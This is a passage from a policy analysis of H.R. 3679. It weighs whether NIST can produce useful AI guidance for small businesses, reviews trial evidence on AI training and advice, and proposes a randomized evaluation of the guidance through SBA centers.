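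That is a respectable following for a technical agency, but even if every member owned a different small business, they would represent only about 0.3 percent of the roughly 6.3 million that have employees, based on figures NIST cites. Many members don't own one, since NIST also invites trade associations and companies that run other firms' IT. But NIST could also reach more small businesses than it has members, because one IT company may apply the advice at 50 small clients.

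Sign-ups do not show whether anyone changed a password or backed up a file, and neither would counts of visits or downloads. An owner may download a ransomware checklist and never open it, and one who follows every step might have taken the same precautions anyway. NIST has apparently not published any measure of the Corner's effect on what firms do, so the claim that it improved their security is plausible but unsupported.

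NIST also set up a forum where owners could describe their needs directly, but it has stopped updating the forum's page. H.R. 3679 would require NIST to report feedback from businesses, so NIST would need a similar channel to collect that feedback.

### What AI material NIST has now

NIST could start with its AI Risk Management Framework, which it calls a "living document" (NIST, 2023). It was still revising the first version in August 2026. In July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. H.R. 3679 would require NIST's guidance to refer to the framework, so small business owners might get a guide based on a version that NIST was about to replace.

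The deletions themselves would make little difference to most small firms, but they would matter more to a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. That company still has to obey the laws against discrimination, so NIST should cover biased results in a small-business guide even if it cuts related passages from the framework.

In July 2024, NIST published a companion document on generative AI that lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. Several of the risks apply directly to small firms, including data leaks and chatbots confidently making things up, which NIST calls "confabulation". A guide for small business owners would have to describe that risk in plain words.

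Much of NIST's newer AI work concerns security. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI, according to the National Law Review. NIST is also preparing lists of security controls for AI systems. A lawyer at Kelley Kronenberg objected that NIST assumed far more experience than most client companies had, since they were still trying to find out which AI tools their employees used. The firm sells advice on this subject, but the complaint is believable because few small firms that use AI have fully integrated it into their work.

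The most recent example is even less relevant to a shopkeeper. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on AI agents, for people who design, deploy or govern such systems. NIST now calls these systems "Super Intelligence (SI)", so an owner looking for advice about a chatbot might not realize that the draft covers the same subject.

NIST's work on testing would be easier to adapt. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the national standards organization ANSI, describes a four-stage draft method for designing one's own AI tests. The accounting firm's trial with 50 receipts is a very small version of the same idea. NIST could reduce the method to a one-page guide to collecting examples with known answers, deciding how many mistakes are acceptable, running the tool, and looking closely at what it got wrong.

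Another possible model is a draft guide to using AI for cybersecurity paperwork. NIST's *Using AI for CSF 2.0 Analysis and Reporting* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 15 October. The guide contains ready-made prompts and requires a person to review the output, and one aim is to cut the time needed for a first draft of a security profile "from weeks to hours", as TechInformed reported. Few small firms spend weeks on such a profile, but NIST could use the same format for tasks they do have, such as writing job advertisements or replying to complaints.

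NIST does not seem to have a general AI guide for small businesses. In December 2023, Eliot said NIST would be "distilling" its AI work into material for them (Livesay, 2023, *NIST expands efforts to address small business community needs*). NIST's May 2026 roundup of new and upcoming small-business resources still did not include an AI guide.

Other organizations have already written some of the missing guidance. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026), produced jointly with other organizations, covers data leaks, unreliable output and weaknesses in suppliers' systems. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Secure Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Small and Medium-sized Businesses* (2026) covers exposed data and cyberattacks. NIST could "identify" both guides within weeks of the bill becoming law. Because both are mainly about security,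 NIST would still need to find or write material that helps owners decide which uses of AI are worthwhile.

### One task from the framework, rewritten for five people

The AI Risk Management Framework contains 72 items. Saxton (2026) paraphrases the first in *NIST AI RMF 1.0* as a duty to understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements for AI. A bank could assign this duty to its lawyers, who would keep a register of relevant laws and review it every few months.

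A five-person office that manages rental homes has no lawyers on staff. Its owner may also be looking for the wrong thing, because the most important rules for the office are ordinary housing and credit laws that mostly don't mention AI. A usable version of the item might read: "For each job you give to AI, write down the rule that applies when a person does it, and who will check the result." The office's answer could fit on one page:

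| Job given to AI | Rule that already applies | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rental listings | The Fair Housing Act generally bars listings that show a preference for, say, tenants without children | The manager reads each listing before posting it |
| Sorting rental applications | The same act covers the choice of tenants, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when a credit report contributes to a rejection | A person makes every decision and sends any notice |
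| Answering tenants' messages | State law often sets how much notice a landlord must give before entering a home | Staff approve any reply about entry, rent or repairs |

The rewritten item is easier to follow because it starts from jobs the office already does. It is also less complete, and a large customer's auditor might not accept it.

NIST could not write this table alone, because other federal agencies enforce the housing and credit laws and the rules on entry differ by state. It would need help from those agencies or a trade association, and it would have to write a different table for a garage or a dental practice.

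NIST would also have to leave out most of the framework. If each of the 72 items took only two hours, the office would need 144 hours, or nearly four weeks of one employee's time. A short guide might keep five or six items, such as listing the tools in use, naming someone responsible and testing a tool before relying on it.

NIST has already condensed its Cybersecurity Framework into a quick-start guide for small firms with few or no security plans (NIST, 2024). It presents such guides as introductions to the full publications, and most owners would want little more than that.

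### The Manufacturing Extension Partnership

Small manufacturers can already get more direct help through NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which supports centers in every state and Puerto Rico. The centers' advisers work with small and medium-sized factories on matters such as production, quality and cybersecurity. Federal money covers part of the cost, and the centers raise the rest from states, clients and other sources.

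For the 200-person manufacturer that wants cameras to spot defective parts, an adviser's visit would probably help more than any document. An adviser who has seen the production line can tell whether the lighting is good enough and whether the company has kept enough pictures of bad parts to test the system. NIST could also turn what advisers learn into case studies for other firms. The partnership already contributes to NIST's writing for small businesses. Savann Thorn, who works there, co-wrote the guide for firms with no employees.

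The partnership's funding has been uncertain. In April 2025 NIST told ten centers that it would not renew their funding, then extended it for the rest of the fiscal year after members of Congress objected. The Trump administration proposed ending federal support for the centers in its fiscal 2026 budget request, but Congress kept funding the program. A center that might lose much of its budget within a year will find it hard to hire someone who knows both factories and AI.

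The centers would also reach only a small share of the businesses the bill is meant to help, because most small businesses are not manufacturers. NIST would have to rely on the SBA's partners to reach shops, restaurants and offices.

### Would the work compete with NIST's other AI duties?

Based on CBO's estimates for two comparable bills, H.R. 3679 would probably cost NIST between $1 million and $2 million over five years. That is $200,000 to $400,000 a year, enough for one or two employees. The lower figure is CBO's estimate for the 2024 bill on AI guidelines. CBO's *S. 4487, Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2024* (2024) put the cost of an earlier version of Cantwell and Moran's bill at $2 million over 2024–2029, but that bill would have required more than H.R. 3679 does.

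NIST's budget is more than $1 billion a year, so it could find this much if its director wanted to. But it has been under pressure to shrink. The administration asked Congress for a large cut to NIST in fiscal 2026, and during 2025 NIST dismissed dozens of recently hired employees while other employees accepted the government's offers to resign. This pressure makes NIST less likely to volunteer for extra work.

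The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, is the strongest candidate for any new AI money. It works with companies to test advanced AI systems, especially for risks to national security. It began as the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

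In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, said that was not enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Babin also wanted more than $20 million.

The committee approved nine other AI and data center bills the same day. Judging by the House Science Committee's summaries, seven of the ten would give NIST new work, including collecting reports of flaws in AI systems, developing templates for documenting models, supporting research on detecting AI-generated content, and improving how data centers measure their energy and water use.

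Guidance for small businesses would take very little money from this work. One employee, at CBO's estimate of $270,000 a year, would cost less than 3 percent of the center's maximum funding for 2026, even if NIST took the whole sum from the center. The work also requires different skills, since someone who tests frontier models for dangerous abilities is unlikely to be the right person to write for a garage owner.

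AI work is more likely to compete with cybersecurity work for staff time within NIST's small-business program. Eliot runs the quarterly calls, writes about new resources, co-wrote the guide for firms with no employees and gives interviews about this work. Others at NIST surely help. But if the same few people took on AI without more staff, their cybersecurity work would slow down, and most owners who need advice on AI also need advice on cybersecurity.

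The center would also have a reason to put national security work ahead of guides for small businesses. Members of Congress would complain if the security work fell behind, but few would notice if a guide came out late.

### Is NIST the right agency to write for shopkeepers?

Babin told the House that NIST "can greatly help American small businesses understand and adopt AI", according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 3679* (2026). There is good reason to agree, because NIST does not sell AI products and so can tell an owner not to buy one. Google, OpenAI and Intuit may also give good advice, but they have less reason to tell an owner that a spreadsheet would be enough.

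NIST can also measure things that owners cannot. In July 2026 it announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers should find it harder to prepare a model for questions they have not seen. NIST could run similar tests on small-business tasks and publish, for example, how often current models misread a handwritten invoice. Many owners would find such results more useful than another list of tips, and H.R. 3679 explicitly allows benchmarks.

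The case against NIST is mostly about its writing and its contacts. In *Cybersecurity Fundamentals* (2026), an introduction to an interview with Eliot, the security company SecurityMetrics claims that most owners think of the Cybersecurity Framework as a "500-page manual" for government contractors. The company cites no survey, and the framework is only about 30 pages long. But owners could easily get that impression from NIST's other publications. In the June 2026 call for small businesses, a NIST specialist presented a guide to supply-chain security whose appendices run past page 300 and suggested starting on page 5 or page 46, which busy owners are unlikely to do.

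The quick-start guides and tip sheets show that NIST can write more simply, and Eliot's program exists largely to do that. NIST's greater weakness is that it has little regular contact with owners outside manufacturing, so it may not notice when a simple guide doesn't cover what they need to know. The SBA's advisers talk to owners every day and would notice.

NIST could therefore do the testing, write a first draft, and have 20 of those advisers use the draft with their clients before NIST publishes anything. This would cost very little, but the bill would not require it.

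## Do guidance and training change how small businesses use AI?

Firms respond to information about AI, but the trial with the clearest gains offered much more than a free guide. In that trial, startups that studied how other companies used AI found more uses for it and earned more revenue. They studied these examples in weekly workshops and had access to thousands of dollars' worth of AI tools. When researchers gave firms only a few facts, the effects were smaller and less consistent. None of the trials appears to have measured whether guidance prevents data leaks.

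### Written information

Three European experiments come closest to testing free written guidance. In each, researchers told randomly chosen firms a few facts about AI during a business survey and told the rest nothing. Random selection should have made the two groups alike in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the information.

In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries in late 2025. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI. Most guessed too low, by 14 percentage points on average for firms in their own country. The researchers then told half of the firms the true shares. The informed firms planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once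 in a thousand surveys, which implies a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. But the informed firms stated their plans in the same survey that had just told them what their competitors were doing, and some firms will not have carried out their plans.

Firms reacted to news about competitors in their own country and hardly at all to news from abroad. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms fear falling behind close rivals and also learn more from similar firms. If learning matters most, NIST should give businesses case studies from their own trade. Fear of falling behind is a less welcome reason to adopt AI, since a roofer who buys a chatbot only because other roofers have one may get nothing for the money. If NIST published adoption rates, it could therefore raise adoption without helping firms choose well.

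A similar experiment in Italy had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half of about 3,000 firms, all with at least 20 employees, the true adoption rates among their competitors. The information raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. It had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, since the Italian firms said whether they would use AI, not how much they would spend on it. About 27 percent already used AI, so the information could not lead them to adopt it.

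The German experiment is the most useful of the three because it followed firms for a year. In June 2024, one group read about studies in which generative AI had raised productivity, and another learned how many firms in its industry used AI, according to the trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024). The information made firms more likely to be using AI a year later, but only where the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions (Menkhoff, 2025, *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*). This result is less reliable because it comes from only part of the sample, but it is encouraging for very small firms, where the person who reads a guide usually makes the decisions.

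All three surveys gave the facts to people who had already agreed to answer questions, whereas NIST would first have to get owners to open the guide. If 5 percent of the 6.3 million small firms with employees opened it, or 315,000 firms, and 2 percent of those started using AI because of it, that would be 6,300 firms. This is 0.1 percent of the total, far too few to show up in the national adoption rate. The guide might still be worth the money. If the work cost $1 million to $2 million over five years, as CBO's estimates for comparable bills suggest, NIST would have spent about $160 to $320 for each firm that started using AI.

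### Case studies taught in workshops

H.R. 3679 requires case studies, and the strongest evidence for the bill comes from a trial of them. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups from around the world, all in a program run by the business school INSEAD. The researchers tested whether firms gain little from AI because they cannot see where it would help.

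Both groups got the same tools and technical lessons. In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the paper, Buteau values the tools at about $25,000 per firm and describes weekly three-hour technical sessions. Each group also had a one-hour weekly workshop, but with different content. The 255 treated startups studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI, such as one that automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. The other 260 covered standard topics, such as working out who their customers were. Because the comparison group also got teaching and attention, those cannot easily explain the results.

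Over ten weeks, the treated startups found 44 percent more uses for AI, or roughly nine each instead of six. They completed 12 percent more tasks. About 72 percent of them gained paying customers, compared with 61 percent of the other group, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

The average revenue gain can mislead, because the largest gains were among the top tenth of firms. In an extreme case, nine startups out of ten might earn $10,000 with or without the case studies, while the tenth earned $100,000 instead of $10,000. Average revenue would still rise to $19,000, also 1.9 times as high. According to Buteau, the real gains were more widespread. But an average that depends heavily on a few firms usually has a wide margin of error, so another group of startups could have had a much smaller gain.

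It would also have been hard to predict which startups would do best. The blogger thinkingaides reports in *The Mapping Problem* that neither founders with technical backgrounds nor startups that began ahead gained more than others. That is good news for NIST, whose readers mostly have no technical training.

In the trial, both groups used AI about equally for writing and research, but the treated startups used it more for work such as product development, where they had to change how the job was done. This suggests that a NIST case study would help the ten-person accounting firm more by following a client's receipts from the shop to the finished tax return, showing where AI helped and where a person still checked, than by listing prompts.

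The effect is unlikely to be as large for an established small business. The founders had chosen an intensive program, could spend up to ten hours on the case studies, and had few settled habits to change. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one firm that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the program with a system that prices bids. The owner of a 20-year-old garage has regular customers, a full day's work and perhaps 20 minutes to read a PDF. The garage's revenue would not double, but it might find one or two more tasks for AI.

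Other studies of group training are weaker. *AI Business Applications Training and Business Outcomes* followed 121 entrepreneurs from underrepresented groups in Britain through four months of AI training. Their digital skills improved between 2023 and 2024, and those whose skills improved more tended to have faster-growing revenue. But there seems to have been no comparison group, and many of the entrepreneurs would have learned something about AI without the course, since millions of people first tried chatbots in those years.

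Better evidence on ordinary small firms should come from four more randomized trials, none of which seems to have published results:

- In Britain, firms that want to improve their use of AI attend a half-day workshop, and researchers test whether AI tools or help with setting them up make a difference, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI adoption in SMEs*. The registration by Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, schedules this help until the end of December 2026.
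- In the Czech Republic, *Creating Ecosystems for Innovation in SMEs* covers a program called AI Klub, which runs a series of workshops for small and medium-sized firms. The trial was due to end in February 2026.
- In Chile, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, planned to test a short, free online course for owners of very small firms. It teaches marketing, stock control, record-keeping and financial planning through examples that use AI. The trial was due to end in October 2026.
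- In Indonesia, *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* offers AI tools to unregistered businesses in large cities, then compares them with businesses that did not get the tools.

The Chilean trial will be the most relevant to H.R. 3679 because the business owners in it study free material on their own. NIST should look for its results before choosing a format.

### Advice for individual firms

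Individual advice can be wrong for the business that gets it. The experiment with entrepreneurs that Imas described ran in Kenya from May to November 2023. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave about half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser, a version of GPT-4 they reached through WhatsApp. The rest got an online guide to running a business. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the average effect was undetectable, but that businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser and stronger ones may have gained over 15 percent.

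In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers attribute this to some owners being better at telling good advice from bad. For example, a chatbot might tell two café owners to cut prices. One ignores the advice because she knows her regulars come for the food, while the other follows it and loses money on every meal. Current models are much better than GPT-4 was in 2023 and probably make fewer outright mistakes, but they still lack information about what a café's customers will pay unless the owner provides it.

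In the startup trial, unlike the Kenyan one, firms that began ahead gained no more than the rest. But the startups were taught where to use AI, whereas the Kenyan owners asked AI for business advice. NIST's guidance would be more like the startup training, though many owners who read it will go on to ask a chatbot for advice too. A page on how to check that advice might help the weaker businesses most. The Kenyan trial doesn't show whether the written guide helped, because every owner in it had either the guide or the AI.

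The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose advisers visit small factories, is the best-studied program of individual advice in the United States. Researchers have compared its clients with other manufacturers for three decades, with mixed results. Ron Jarmin's 1996 paper, *Measuring the Impact of the Manufacturing Extension Partnership*, covered eight centers in two states and linked participation to faster growth in productivity but not in sales. *Evaluating the Impact of MEP Services on Establishment Performance* reached no clear conclusion for 1997 to 2002. Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues then found higher productivity and sales per worker among clients for 2002 to 2007, except for some business sizes, industries and services. Clients were also more likely to survive.

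Those findings are much more modest than the figures the program's supporters cite. The Wisconsin Technology Council, for example, cites a study that found an economic return of $13.40 per federal dollar in fiscal 2019. Such estimates rely heavily on what clients report in NIST's own survey. The National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) notes that the survey covers only firms that took part. Different firms may also calculate the same benefit differently.

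Surveys of clients also suffer from selection bias, which would weaken the growth figures in S. 3888's yearly reports too. Suppose a town has 1,000 shops and business advice has no effect on them. Ambitious shops grow by 10 percent a year and steady ones by 2 percent, but the ambitious ones are much more likely to seek advice, so shops that seek advice grow faster on average than those that don't.

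| | Ambitious shops | Steady shops | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought advice | 100 | 50 | 7.3% |
| Did not seek advice | 100 | 750 | 2.9% |

The advised shops grow two and a half times as fast because more of their owners are ambitious, which makes the program look very successful even though the advice does nothing. Comparing shops of the same size, age and location could still mislead, because no database records ambition. A lottery would solve this problem. If all 150 shops applied and an adviser took 75 at random, both halves would have about the same share of ambitious owners and would grow by about 7.3 percent, so the town could see that the advice had no effect.

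The bias is a concern in studies of the manufacturing program because the program probably attracts firms "already on the path to higher productivity", according to *An Evaluation of the MEP*, a review of the research. Jarmin tried to correct for this statistically, and later researchers used comparison groups, but these methods can adjust only for differences that show up in the data in some form.

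Studies of this quality are hard to find for Small Business Development Centers, which matter more for H.R. 3679 because they would distribute the guidance. The centers report their clients' new jobs and sales, but those figures have the same weakness. Research from other countries is somewhat encouraging. IFC's *Upgrading Businesses for More and Modern Jobs* (2025), a review by the World Bank's private-sector arm, found mixed effects on employment that varied with the type, intensity and duration of the help. In one program, individual consulting led to job growth that lasted five years.

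The factory studies tested visits, so they would support H.R. 3679 only if advisers met in person with owners to work through NIST's guide. The bill permits these meetings but does not fund them.

### Subsidies

Subsidies did not solve the problem of reaching small-business owners in Britain. Help to Grow: Digital combined a free advice website with vouchers worth up to £5,000 that covered half the cost of new software, according to the UK government's *Help to Grow* evaluation page. The government hoped to help up to 100,000 firms over three years, but it closed the scheme in February 2023, little more than a year after launch, because far fewer had taken part.

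The rules probably discouraged some owners, because firms could use the vouchers only for approved products they were buying for the first time. Many owners may also have seen no need for new software at any price. Similarly, few US owners without plans to use AI name cost as a reason.

The scheme's low take-up is a warning for NIST, since a website offering a £5,000 voucher ought to attract more visitors than one offering only advice. However, it does not show that the advice was bad, and firms that read it without claiming a voucher may have benefited. H.R. 3679 also has two advantages over the scheme, because NIST could find out whether owners are interested while spending very little, and the SBA's partners already see many owners in person.

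### Does guidance prevent harm?

The trials measured how much firms used AI and how well those firms did afterwards. They provide little evidence on errors, leaks or unsuitable uses, although half the argument for involving NIST is that it could help firms avoid these problems.

The startup trial counted completed tasks but did not measure the quality of the work, as thinkingaides points out. Some uses looked risky. One startup had AI write clinical trial plans, apparently without an expert to check them, and another replaced its part-time designer with AI. If a firm completed 112 tasks instead of 100 but its error rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, it would make four or five mistakes instead of two, and correcting them might take more time than the firm had saved.

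Adopting AI can also lower a business's productivity before raising it. McElheran, Yang and Kroff (2026) found this pattern among US manufacturers, with older firms faring worse. An office adopting a chatbot would probably see a smaller dip, because a chatbot requires less reorganization than industrial AI. A guide could at least warn owners to expect some lost time. The early dip might look like failure in a trial that ended after three months.

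Guidance can make users more careful and still increase the total amount of risky use if it also persuades more businesses to adopt AI. For example, if 25 of 100 small offices use a chatbot and 40 percent of those users paste in client data, ten offices are at risk. If a guide persuades five more offices to start and cuts the risky share to 30 percent, the number falls to nine. If it cuts the share only to 35 percent, the number rises to between ten and eleven. NIST would need to measure both adoption and behavior to know whether the guidance had reduced risky use.

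### How NIST could test its resources

The SBA's advice network is well suited to a randomized trial. NIST could not easily train advisers at all of the network's 900-odd locations at once, so some would have to wait even without a trial. A lottery would be a fair way to decide which ones.

NIST and the SBA could recruit 90 development centers and ask each to enroll about 33 clients who had come in for any reason, such as a loan or a lease. Recruiting only people who asked about AI would leave out the owners whom the bill's supporters most want to reach. The clients would answer a first survey before a lottery picked 45 centers whose advisers would give their clients the guide. The other 45 would advise clients as usual and get the guide a year later.

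Drawing lots among centers is better than drawing lots among clients, because advisers who have read the guide would find it hard to withhold its advice from half of their clients. But it requires more firms, since clients of the same center tend to resemble one another. If the guide raised the share of firms with a rule about which data staff may give to AI from 20 percent to 27 percent, the trial would need about 900 completed follow-up surveys in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. NIST would have just enough if 60 percent of the roughly 3,000 clients replied.

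A seven-point difference is a lot to expect from a free guide. If half the clients in the first group read it and a tenth of those in the second found it online, readership would differ by only 40 points, so the guide would have to change about 18 of every 100 firms that read it to produce a seven-point gap. NIST would need around 2,600 replies in each group to detect a four-point gap. The smaller trial would still be worth running, because it could show whether the guide had a large effect or, at best, a modest one.

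NIST could add a second lottery at little cost, giving half the clients at the centers with the guide an hour with an adviser to apply it to their own business. If far more firms changed how they use AI after the hour than with the guide alone, Congress would have a good argument for paying for advisers' time instead of more documents. With about 450 replies in each half, the trial could detect a difference of roughly eight percentage points.

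The choice of outcomes matters as much as the number of firms:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Suitable use | Owners list the jobs they give to AI, and a reviewer who doesn't know which firms had the guide rates each one |
| Decisions against AI | Owners name tools they tested and rejected, and explain why |
| Protecting client data | Owners use their usual AI tool to answer a made-up client's letter, and researchers record whether they remove the personal details |
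| Catching errors | Owners check ten receipts that AI has read, two of them wrongly |
| Time and cost | Owners estimate hours saved, hours spent on corrections and monthly spending on AI |
| Sales and survival | The Census Bureau links the firms to its confidential records after two or three years |

The exercises with the letter and the receipts matter most. Owners who have just read a guide know what they are supposed to say about client data, so their survey answers may be better than their habits. The exercises can't fully replace watching owners at work, but they are harder to pass by repeating the guide's advice. Actual leaks would be too rare to use as a measure. If 1 percent of firms had a leak each year and the guide halved that rate, a trial would need nearly 4,700 firms in each group to detect the change, and more after allowing for similarities among firms at the same center.

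Revenue would be a poor main outcome for a similar reason, since small firms' sales vary widely from year to year. If a typical firm's growth differs from the average by 50 percentage points, NIST would need more than 15,000 firms in each group to detect a two-point gain. Linking to Census records would cost little per firm, though, and researchers have already used such records to study the manufacturing program.

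If NIST ran follow-up surveys after six and twelve months, it would have time to include the results in the report that the bill would require within four years. At $50 for each completed survey, the first round and one follow-up would cost about $240,000, roughly as much as a year of the guidance work. A university with its own research grant could cover much of that cost. NIST would also have to plan early, because federal agencies generally need approval from the White House budget office before they ask ten or more people the same questions, and approval often takes months.
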